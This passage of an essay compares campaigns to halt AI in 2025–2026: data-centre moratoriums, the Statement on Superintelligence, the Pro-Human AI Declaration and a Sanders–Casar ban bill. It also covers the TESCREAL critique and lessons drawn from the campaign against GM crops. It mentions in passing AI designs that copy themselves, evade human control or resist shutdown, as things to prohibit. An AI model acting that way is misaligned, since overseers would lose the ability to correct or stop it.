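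Several organisations from the earlier campaigns signed, including Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US and the Science and Environmental Health Network, which had promoted the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle since 1998. Two New York branches of McKibben's group Third Act also signed, as did eight local climate groups with "350" in their names. McKibben himself isn't on the list because it consists of organisations. ETC Group and the Center for Genetics and Society did not sign. Neither did PauseAI, a protest group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, nor any other leading AI risk group.

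The moratorium would still have slowed AI development, since companies train larger models by adding computers. But existing data centres could have kept running, and companies could have built new ones abroad. Construction could have resumed once Congress had passed its rules, whatever the computers were for. A data centre that ran on solar power and used little water would meet most of the letter's objections, even if a company used it to train a superintelligence.

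### From the letter to Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction of new AI data centres. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, an appeal that supporters could send to their representatives, gives much the same reasons as the December letter. It adds that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had joined the call for a moratorium. Like the letter, it doesn't mention loss of control.

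The Rachel Carson Council, named after the woman who wrote *Silent Spring*, made a more general argument for the bill. According to its *Action Alert*, Carson taught that when people don't understand the full consequences of a new technology, they should pause and evaluate it before the damage is done. The council applied this reasoning only to power grids, household bills, water and fossil fuels, though it applies at least as well to superintelligence as to data centres.

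In June 2026 more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, sent Congress another letter organised by Food & Water Watch. According to the group's announcement, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the signatories wanted to halt new "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that technology companies use. The December letter had covered new data centres of every size. Greenpeace had similarly narrowed its demand on nanotechnology to focus on free particles.

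*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reported that data centres were a major subject in the November midterms, and that leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium that month after a widespread backlash over energy costs and the environment. None of the campaigns against cloning, nanomaterials or gene drives had attracted so many organisations or mattered so much in an American election. Congress had not passed the moratorium bill by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes.

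Some environmentalists linked the two dangers. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published on Resilience, a site run by the Post Carbon Institute, presented a proposed Limits to AI Act to address threats to both "humanity and the natural world". Former heads of government had also linked them in February 2024, when The Elders, a group of retired leaders, joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter on long-term threats that covered climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute lists 2,672 signatures for the letter.

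A later declaration on AI from The Elders warns of potentially catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and says that data centres are draining water reserves in dry regions. Its signers include Bengio and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led the UN commission that popularised the term "sustainable development". But the declaration accepts that AI is here to stay, and calls on governments to change AI's direction rather than halt it.

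### Conservatives before the superintelligence statement

Religious conservatives had been writing about AI for some years but had shown little interest in stopping it. In 2019 evangelical leaders issued a statement of twelve articles, which Christianity Today (2019) described as based on God's power as the author of life and the belief that people bear God's image. The policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention helped produce it. The convention's president had wanted people to leave genetic engineering alone entirely in 1983, but the 2019 statement offered guidance for the future of AI.

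In January 2025 *First Things* published *A Future for the Family*, a statement by a group of American conservatives, with five authors and 28 other signers. The group had close links to the old bioethics council. Robert P. George had been a member, and Yuval Levin and O. Carter Snead had worked on the staff. Another signer, *The New Atlantis* editor Ari Schulman, had argued in 2009 that minds are not like computers. The journal noted in *Messages in a Bottle* that several of its editors and authors had signed.

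The statement warns that technology will "supplant the human person" and make the family biologically unnecessary. Its first principle, which closely resembles Kass's views, is to treat chronic disease rather than pursue radical life extension. It also opposes AI sexual companions and calls for policy that balances the pace of automation with help for workers who lose their jobs. But it does not mention superintelligence, extinction or a halt to AI development.

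The statement's friendliness to the industry had a political reason. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) explains that an alliance of pro-family and technology interests had helped to elect President Trump, and the two now had to govern together. The New Atlantis' *Stop Hacking Humans*, a companion essay, called that alliance unlikely and asked leaders to favour technologies that heal people. An alliance with environmental groups would also have been hard, since the statement opposes rules that promote electric cars.

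### The Vatican

The Vatican went further towards the concerns of AI risk advocates, though mainly when discussing war. In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged them to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Francis approved, repeats the appeal. It reports some AI researchers' fear that such weapons pose an "existential risk", even to humanity, and says that this danger demands serious attention.

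The note also describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The Vatican agrees with Kass and Schulman on this point, but it still took the danger of such weapons seriously. Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, told the cardinals that month that AI brought new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He compared it to the industrial revolution, which an earlier Pope Leo had addressed in defence of workers.

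### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Companies could continue to build other kinds of AI. An introductory note lists the signers' concerns, including unemployment, loss of freedom and dignity, national security risks and possible human extinction.

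Nearly 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's newsletter, and the total later passed 134,000. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names AI researchers alongside Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the pope on AI, whose signature was also reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Benanti's signature did not commit the Vatican. The announcement names only a few dozen people, and none of the restraint campaigners is among them, though they may have signed without being named.

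Kim, a religious signer, thought AI could relieve suffering but objected to rushing to build machines "we cannot control". Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and said they were unnecessary because people could cure diseases with ordinary AI tools. Moore's argument is close to that of McKibben's *Enough*, though neither he nor Kim relied on the idea that limits are good in themselves.

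The statement's two conditions make it a moratorium, and its critics treated it as one. Russell disagreed, saying it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, set out the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that without worldwide agreement someone would build superintelligence anyway, and that a worldwide body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerously powerful. ETC Group's Pat Mooney had earlier voiced a similar fear about nanotechnology, that governments would use its dangers as an excuse for control.

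Supporters replied that countries already ban unsafe technologies without a world government. Such bans work for a drug or a pesticide, which each country can keep out of its own shops, but less well for a machine that might endanger everyone wherever it was built. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the statement's lack of definitions by saying that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a short statement, but a law would need the definitions.

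Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "never". He objected to the safety condition because he could not see how the research needed to meet it could proceed. The President's Council on Bioethics had noticed the same difficulty with reproductive cloning in 2002. The problem is less severe for AI, since researchers can study systems weaker than a superintelligence. One of the main disagreements among AI researchers is whether the results would still hold for a much more capable machine.

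A reader of Mowshowitz's blog doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. The phone is a poor example because billions of people chose to buy one, though only after companies had put phones on sale. The statement requires public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Neither the statement nor the 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing specifies how to measure public support, but a government could probably use a referendum or a vote in parliament for either.

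### The pro-human declaration

Conservatives and AI risk groups formed a more definite alliance in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute described the members as faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. Their declaration resulted from a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January, according to the institute's published copy.

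*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. One repeats the Statement on Superintelligence, including its two conditions. Another bars designers from building AI that can copy itself, improve itself without people, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration sets no condition for lifting this rule, so the rule amounts to a permanent ban on certain designs. Joy had based his case for relinquishment on machines that copy and improve themselves, though the declaration doesn't cite him.

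Other principles resemble bioconservative views. Under these principles, AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, or make people feeble. Governments must not treat AI systems as legal persons, whereas the transhumanist James Hughes wanted legal personhood for intelligent machines. The opening also includes a complaint that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity.

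*The New Atlantis*, the journal where Kass and his allies had argued against human enhancement, endorsed the declaration as an organisation, and Schulman signed it himself. He could do so without changing his mind about computers, because the declaration is about who controls AI and doesn't assume that machines have minds. Three other people from *A Future for the Family* also signed: Ryan T. Anderson, Clare Morell and Michael Toscano. Their statement fourteen months earlier had not mentioned superintelligence, but they now joined PauseAI, ControlAI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI in calling for a prohibition on it.

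Like Rifkin's statement on cloning, the declaration brought together people who would disagree about related questions. MIRI's best-known leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, have recommended making people more intelligent so that they can solve the alignment problem. London Futurists, a group chaired by the transhumanist David Wood, also endorsed the declaration, and a staff member at Drexler's Foresight Institute signed it. They may distinguish improving people from "altering" humanity, but Kass would not.

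By May 2026 most of the older campaigners had not signed, including Joy, McKibben, Fukuyama, Kass, Rifkin, Mooney and Richard Hayes. The Center for Genetics and Society, ETC Group, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had not endorsed it either. Their absence doesn't show that they objected. Fukuyama and McKibben had both expressed alarm about AI in their own writing, and some of the others may never have been invited.

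The environmental movement is nearly absent too. A few small groups endorsed the declaration, among them the Arizona Green Party and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, but none of its 33 principles concerns energy, water or the climate. It therefore omits the main complaint an organisation like Greenpeace has about AI, much as the data-centre letter omits the main concern of AI risk advocates.

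Progressive Democrats of America, on the left of the Democratic Party, signed both the declaration and the December 2025 letter. Demand Progress campaigned for the data-centre bill, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*, and its education fund endorsed the declaration. Both are political organisations with many causes, so they had less reason to choose between the two campaigns.

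### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders, who had already sponsored the data-centre moratorium, introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in the House's 2001 cloning bill.

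The permanent ban is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, since neither scientific agreement nor public support would lift it. Its definition may be too broad, because AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks and a court would have to decide how many are enough for the ban to apply. The part about destroying humanity has a clearer purpose but is harder to test safely.

Sanders defended the bill with the argument used by AI risk advocates, asking whether people really wanted a machine that "could act independently of human control". The supporters named in the report were employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The report named no environmental group, church or bioconservative organisation. Sanders had now proposed two halts to AI within a year, and the known campaigners for each were largely different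 people.

Sanders is also a link between these bills and the alliance against human cloning, because he voted for the House ban in 2001. In September 2026 he attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Bannon. His superintelligence bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both it and the data-centre bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

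### The demands compared

| Demand | What would stop | Until when | Main grounds | Signers or supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of AI more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | AI researchers and technologists; McKibben supported it publicly |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing specified | – | Extinction | AI researchers, company heads, McKibben |
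| *A Future for the Family*, January 2025 | No general halt; opposes certain uses of technology | – | Human dignity and the family | Schulman, Levin, George, Snead, Anderson |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Loss of control, extinction, freedom, dignity | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Benanti, Kim, Moore, Bannon |
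| Data-centre letter, December 2025 | Approval and construction of new data centres | Adequate regulations | Energy, water, climate, bills, jobs | Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US, Science and Environmental Health Network, two Third Act branches |
| Pro-human declaration, March 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Human control, family, liberty, concentrated power | *The New Atlantis*, Schulman, Anderson, PauseAI, ControlAI, Progressive Democrats of America |
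| Pro-human declaration, March 2026 | AI designed to copy itself, improve itself without people or resist shutdown | No end | Human control | The same |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | Federal protections | Energy, water, climate and bills, according to environmental supporters | Food & Water Watch, Rachel Carson Council, Demand Progress |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence | No end | Loss of control | Employees of AI companies and other experts |
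| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Development of the most advanced AI | New federal safety rules | Loss of control | The same |

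## Why the restraint campaigners and AI risk advocates stayed apart

By the end of 2026 a few people from the older campaigns had joined AI risk advocates in opposing superintelligence, while the large environmental groups campaigned mainly against data centres. The table lists six possible reasons for the separation, drawn from participants, commentators and the history itself, with what should have happened if each one mattered. The writings of the people involved support some of these reasons, and others are inferences from the order of events.

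| Possible reason | What should have followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI looked remote | Campaigners would take up loss of control once AI improved | Documents |
| The two sides had different grounds | They would campaign separately even against advanced AI | Documents |
| Each side saw the other as an opponent | They would stay apart even where they wanted the same thing | Documents |
| Climate absorbed attention and money, and embryo politics divided left from right | Environmental groups would take up AI mainly where it affected the climate | Documents on attention; inference on money and embryos |
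| Ridicule of grey goo made campaigners avoid speculative dangers | They would drop such dangers after 2003 | Inference |
| The left took extinction warnings for company publicity | Distrust would grow after company heads signed a warning in 2023 | Documents for critics of AI; inference for environmental groups |

### Distant machines and nearby data centres

Greenpeace had a documented reason to leave AI alone, since Arnall had predicted in its 2003 study that people then alive would not see full AI. But campaigners opposed other technologies that did not yet exist. ETC Group wanted laboratories to stop work on assemblers that leading chemists thought impossible, and Richard Hayes's network campaigned against designer babies years before anyone could edit an embryo. Pat Mooney did not think AI was far off, yet he did not call for a separate halt to it.

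Once AI improved, some environmentalists began to worry about it. McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The environmental writer Richard Heinberg (2023), in *MuseLetter #363*, warned that AI could speed up the crises people already face, and asked whether someone driving off a cliff needs a faster car. An article on Resilience called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that people can, a crucial threshold because it could set its own goals, which is close to what AI risk advocates fear. But the large organisations did not follow these individuals.

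The organisations object mostly to things they can see and measure. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein said that AI had always been "very real, material data centers" with many exploited people working behind them. In her view, technology companies had once wanted to look green, and Amazon had invested heavily in renewable energy, but they could not keep their climate promises while racing one another to build AI. The Nation (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65 per cent to 24, mainly because they feared higher electricity bills, which people can do without having any opinion about superintelligence.

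But groups with different reasons can still work together when they make the same demand. Anti-abortion groups and Friends of the Earth opposed cloning for different reasons, yet they lobbied the Senate together because they agreed on an act that the law should forbid. *The New Atlantis* worried about human dignity and PauseAI about human control, and both endorsed the pro-human declaration's prohibition on superintelligence. Environmental groups and AI risk advocates mostly want to stop different things. Environmental groups oppose the construction of buildings, while AI risk advocates oppose the development of a particular kind of machine.

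### Before there was a halt to join

In the early 2000s the two sides were open opponents, as the 2004 exchange between Fukuyama and Bostrom showed. For about two decades the AI risk advocates also hardly asked for restraint, which gave the restraint campaigners another reason not to join them.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, recalled that people in her field had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence. When that looked too hard, they still dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI as unrealistic. By her account, some feared that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers. Others had friends who were building AI and did not want to lose their goodwill. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives, and some who valued what technology had done for people found it painful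 to be even "superficially on the side of Luddism".

Grace was describing only one part of a large community, but these reasons would have made an alliance with McKibben or ETC Group unattractive even to someone who had never read Bostrom's attack on bioconservatives.

Hostility from the other direction became more explicit in 2023. The Center for Genetics and Society, which had organised the left against cloning, reposted on its website an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres (2023), *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The acronym, TESCREAL, refers to a group of beliefs that Torres holds responsible for the pursuit of AGI. The subject suited a group that had warned of commercial eugenics for more than twenty years, though reposting the essay does not amount to endorsing it.

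### The TESCREAL paper

Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru set out the full argument in an academic paper in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, while Extropians and cosmists, who are nearly the same, want people to settle space and to create or become new kinds of minds. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's judgement. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

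Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many organisations were trying to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of funding links between these organisations, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres divided eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton began the first in the 19th century, and its supporters tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Because 20th-century eugenicists had first developed transhumanism, Gebru and Torres saw the whole bundle as descended from eugenics.

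Gebru and Torres argued that the seven groups also resemble one another today. Many people belong to several of them. Members expect AGI to bring utopia or catastrophe, and some who warn of extinction still think the possible benefits justify the risk. Gebru and Torres quoted prominent figures to show that the prejudices of the first wave survive, and they saw the community's preoccupation with IQ as another trace of that wave. They also named billionaires connected with these ideas, including Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, and said that such people had contributed tens of billions of dollars.

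Gebru and Torres also argued, independently of this history, that any attempt to build a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe because nobody can draw up an adequate test for it. An engineer can test a program that transcribes speech, because everyone knows what it should do. Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" of this kind. They added that the pursuit of AGI consumes enormous resources and does most harm to people who are already badly off. On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

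Someone from the older campaigns could agree with much of the paper, which combines the left's fear of eugenics with environmental objections and distrust of large companies. The paper also gives them a reason to see AI risk advocates as part of the problem.

Brennan granted that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky, who wants a halt, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI as fast as possible, share many assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections. But Brennan objected that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan thought the real disagreement was about facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about the climate, whatever their philosophy.

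Other replies came from the left and from effective altruists. James Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy. They were still contesting the label on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* in July 2025. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces the critics' language about utopia to 20th-century theological disputes over whether progress would bring about a Christian golden age. This reply has the same weakness as the history of eugenics it answers, because where an idea came from does not show whether it is true. Gebru and Torres were right about the transhumanist background of several early AI risk organisers, but Hinton and Russell reached similar fears without it.

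The opponents are surprisingly close on what should stop. Gebru and Torres think nobody should be trying to build AGI. Brennan noted that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for slowing or halting technological innovation in general, which goes further than Joy did. Torres and Yudkowsky both want AI research to stop but remain opponents, so hostility has kept some people apart even where their demands agree. That hostility has not faded. *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, builds on the thesis and argues that AI safety researchers' calculations about catastrophe have shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish.

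### Warnings that looked like publicity

Distrust became more visible once AI executives began to sign warnings. After the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that critics saw the warning as hype and pointed instead to exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference", and that many other AI ethics researchers expressed outrage at the calls for a pause.

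Nicolas Kayser-Bril developed the charge in more detail in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He argued that AI executives talk up future dangers so that politicians neglect present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. He contrasted this with the American cigarette companies, which decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Some AI executives called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules.

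This shows that companies could benefit from the warnings, but not that they invented them. AI risk advocates had made the argument for two decades, and leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* adds that most major technology executives play down or dismiss the danger of extinction. Kayser-Bril did not claim to have found a plan, and thought executives had more likely noticed a useful story than met to agree on one.

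Many writers on the left also doubted that AI could do much. In early 2026 *The left is missing out on AI*, by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer, collected examples, including the novelist Cory Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans replied that a system may need to represent the world to predict words well across millions of cases, and that newer models also learn to work through problems in steps. He thought that conservative magazines understood AI better and that nothing on the left matched the philosophical depth of *The New Atlantis*.

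The left was never unanimous about AI risk, though. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Katrina vanden Heuvel (2023) took the question seriously in her *Nation* article *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*, and Bernie Sanders has since tried to ban superintelligence. Progressives also disagreed about Kagan-Kans's article. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejected his diagnosis, while Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agreed that the left risked losing the political argument.

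These views come mostly from magazine writers and AI ethics researchers, and it is an inference that Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth shared them. The AI Now Institute, which published Klein's remarks, also wrote guidance for opponents of data centres, so environmental campaigners may have learned about AI largely from critics of the industry. But suspicion of AI companies' warnings cannot explain why the two sides were apart before 2023, because the companies had issued few warnings by then.

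### Climate, embryos and ridicule

McKibben's move from *Enough* to the climate movement is the best evidence that climate change occupied people who might otherwise have worked on AI. When many environmental groups finally took up AI, they focused on data centres, which added to a problem they were already fighting.

It is less certain whether money followed attention. Answering that would require the groups' budgets, with spending on technology separated from spending on climate. AI risk advocates did have their own donors. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding staff for several leading senators on AI policy. Advocates with such access had less need for an environmental group's lobbyists.

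Disputes over embryos had weakened the coalition against cloning by 2005, so AI risk advocates probably had no working alliance of left and right to approach. Those disputes explain little about the separation after 2023, because AI raises no question about embryos. Both conservatives and progressives signed the pro-human declaration, but the large environmental groups did not.

Ridicule over grey goo may have put campaigners off AI. After the press took up grey goo in 2003, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth concentrated on loose nanoparticles and skin creams, and they may have concluded that talk of runaway machines damages a campaign. But activists had preferred tangible dangers well before that. In the 1990s, as Harrison noted, opponents of genetically modified crops warned of toxic food and damaged ecosystems. ETC Group, whose work had started the grey goo controversy, also went on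 warning about green goo and later campaigned against gene drives. A letter or memoir in which a campaigner gave the ridicule as a reason for avoiding AI would make this explanation much stronger.

### What AI risk advocates learned from the older campaigns

By 2022 some AI risk advocates were studying campaigns that people in their movement had once opposed. Grace listed technologies that societies had slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including genetically modified food, gene drives, human cloning and human genetic engineering. Countries had held back from human genetic engineering even though they had no explicit agreement against it and Grace thought it would have made them more competitive.

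Grace also argued that people can slow a technology without understanding it in detail. Public dislike had seriously impeded genetic engineering, and regulators often delay things without meaning to. Grace was responding to colleagues who thought that the argument about AI was too difficult for the public, or that ignorant officials would write useless rules.

The comparison makes stopping AI look easier than it is. Few couples need embryo editing, so governments gave up little by forbidding it, whereas AI already has many paying users. Caution can also do harm. In one of Grace's own examples, the United States barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

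Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, examined one campaign closely. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading about genetically modified crops, a survey of six historians, and another 10 hours on how protest movements work. The conclusions of the companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), are less secure because the research took only two to four hours per case.

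Most Europeans had paid little attention to genetically modified crops before 1996. Opposition then rose within three years from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Harrison attributed the rise to protest, hostile newspapers and "trigger events", meaning shocks that change how the public sees an issue. Two of these events, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had no logical connection with the crops.

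Some governments imposed national bans in 1997, and Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new modified crops, enough to stop approvals across the European Union for several years. By then, sympathetic Green politicians were in government in several countries.

Harrison concluded that small protests can work, but that an American pause in AI would be hard to win soon because no party in power supported one. Governments also saw AI as a strategic race, and a boycott would not hurt its developers much because they were already losing money. Harrison advised protesters to stop quoting probabilities of extinction and to talk about injustice, such as a few executives deciding the future for everyone. Artists looked like promising allies, but campaigners against algorithmic discrimination did not, because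 one such group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had described fears of extinction as "corporate-funded junk science".

A reader objected that Europe's restrictions on these crops had been a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated them and that scientists consider them safe. The study is therefore evidence that a movement can stop a technology whether or not stopping it is justified.

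The campaign against data centres has since gained much of what Harrison thought AI protests lacked, including a grievance people can see on their electricity bills and politicians willing to act on it. Environmentalists have also reached Grace's conclusion that nobody has to accept a technology as inevitable. In April 2026 The Nation compared AI executives with fossil fuel executives, who had long claimed that their own product was inevitable.

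### Would an alliance have helped?

An alliance in 2003 would have had nothing to ask for, because the Singularity Institute hoped to build superintelligence. The case for an alliance is stronger after 2023. Harrison found that combining farmers, consumer groups, scientists and churches had strengthened the campaign against modified crops. In three American polls in 2023, between 51 and 69 per cent of respondents supported a pause in some AI development, but in another poll fewer than one in 200 named AI as their most important political issue. Environmental groups could have turned some of that mild support into votes. Their moratorium would also help reduce the computing power available for AI, which was one of the purposes on Grace's list.

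A broad coalition can easily end up with a vague demand, as Rifkin's did on cloning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes fields that share terms such as "alignment" but differ in motives and scope. Campaigners who agreed to demand "safe AI" might discover later that some meant fair hiring software and others meant no superintelligence. Harrison thought a large, squabbling coalition would do worse than a smaller one whose members agreed.

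An alliance would also risk losing conservative support. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* used McKibben's signature on the extinction statement to dismiss AI risk as a repeat of climate alarm. Conservatives such as Steve Bannon oppose superintelligence, and some might leave a campaign that also demanded climate policy. A lasting law would probably need votes from both parties, so losing conservatives could hurt the campaign more than gaining Greenpeace's members would help it.

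Working together on a single bill would avoid some of these problems. Opponents of cloning kept separate coalitions and coordinated by e-mail, so each coalition could give its own reasons. Environmental groups and AI risk advocates could do the same for a law that limited very large data centres and required safety checks on the AI trained there. But each side would have to defend a condition that matters more to the other. AI risk advocates would have to insist on rules for water and electricity, and environmental groups would have to insist that even a solar-powered data centre stay closed because of the AI it might produce.
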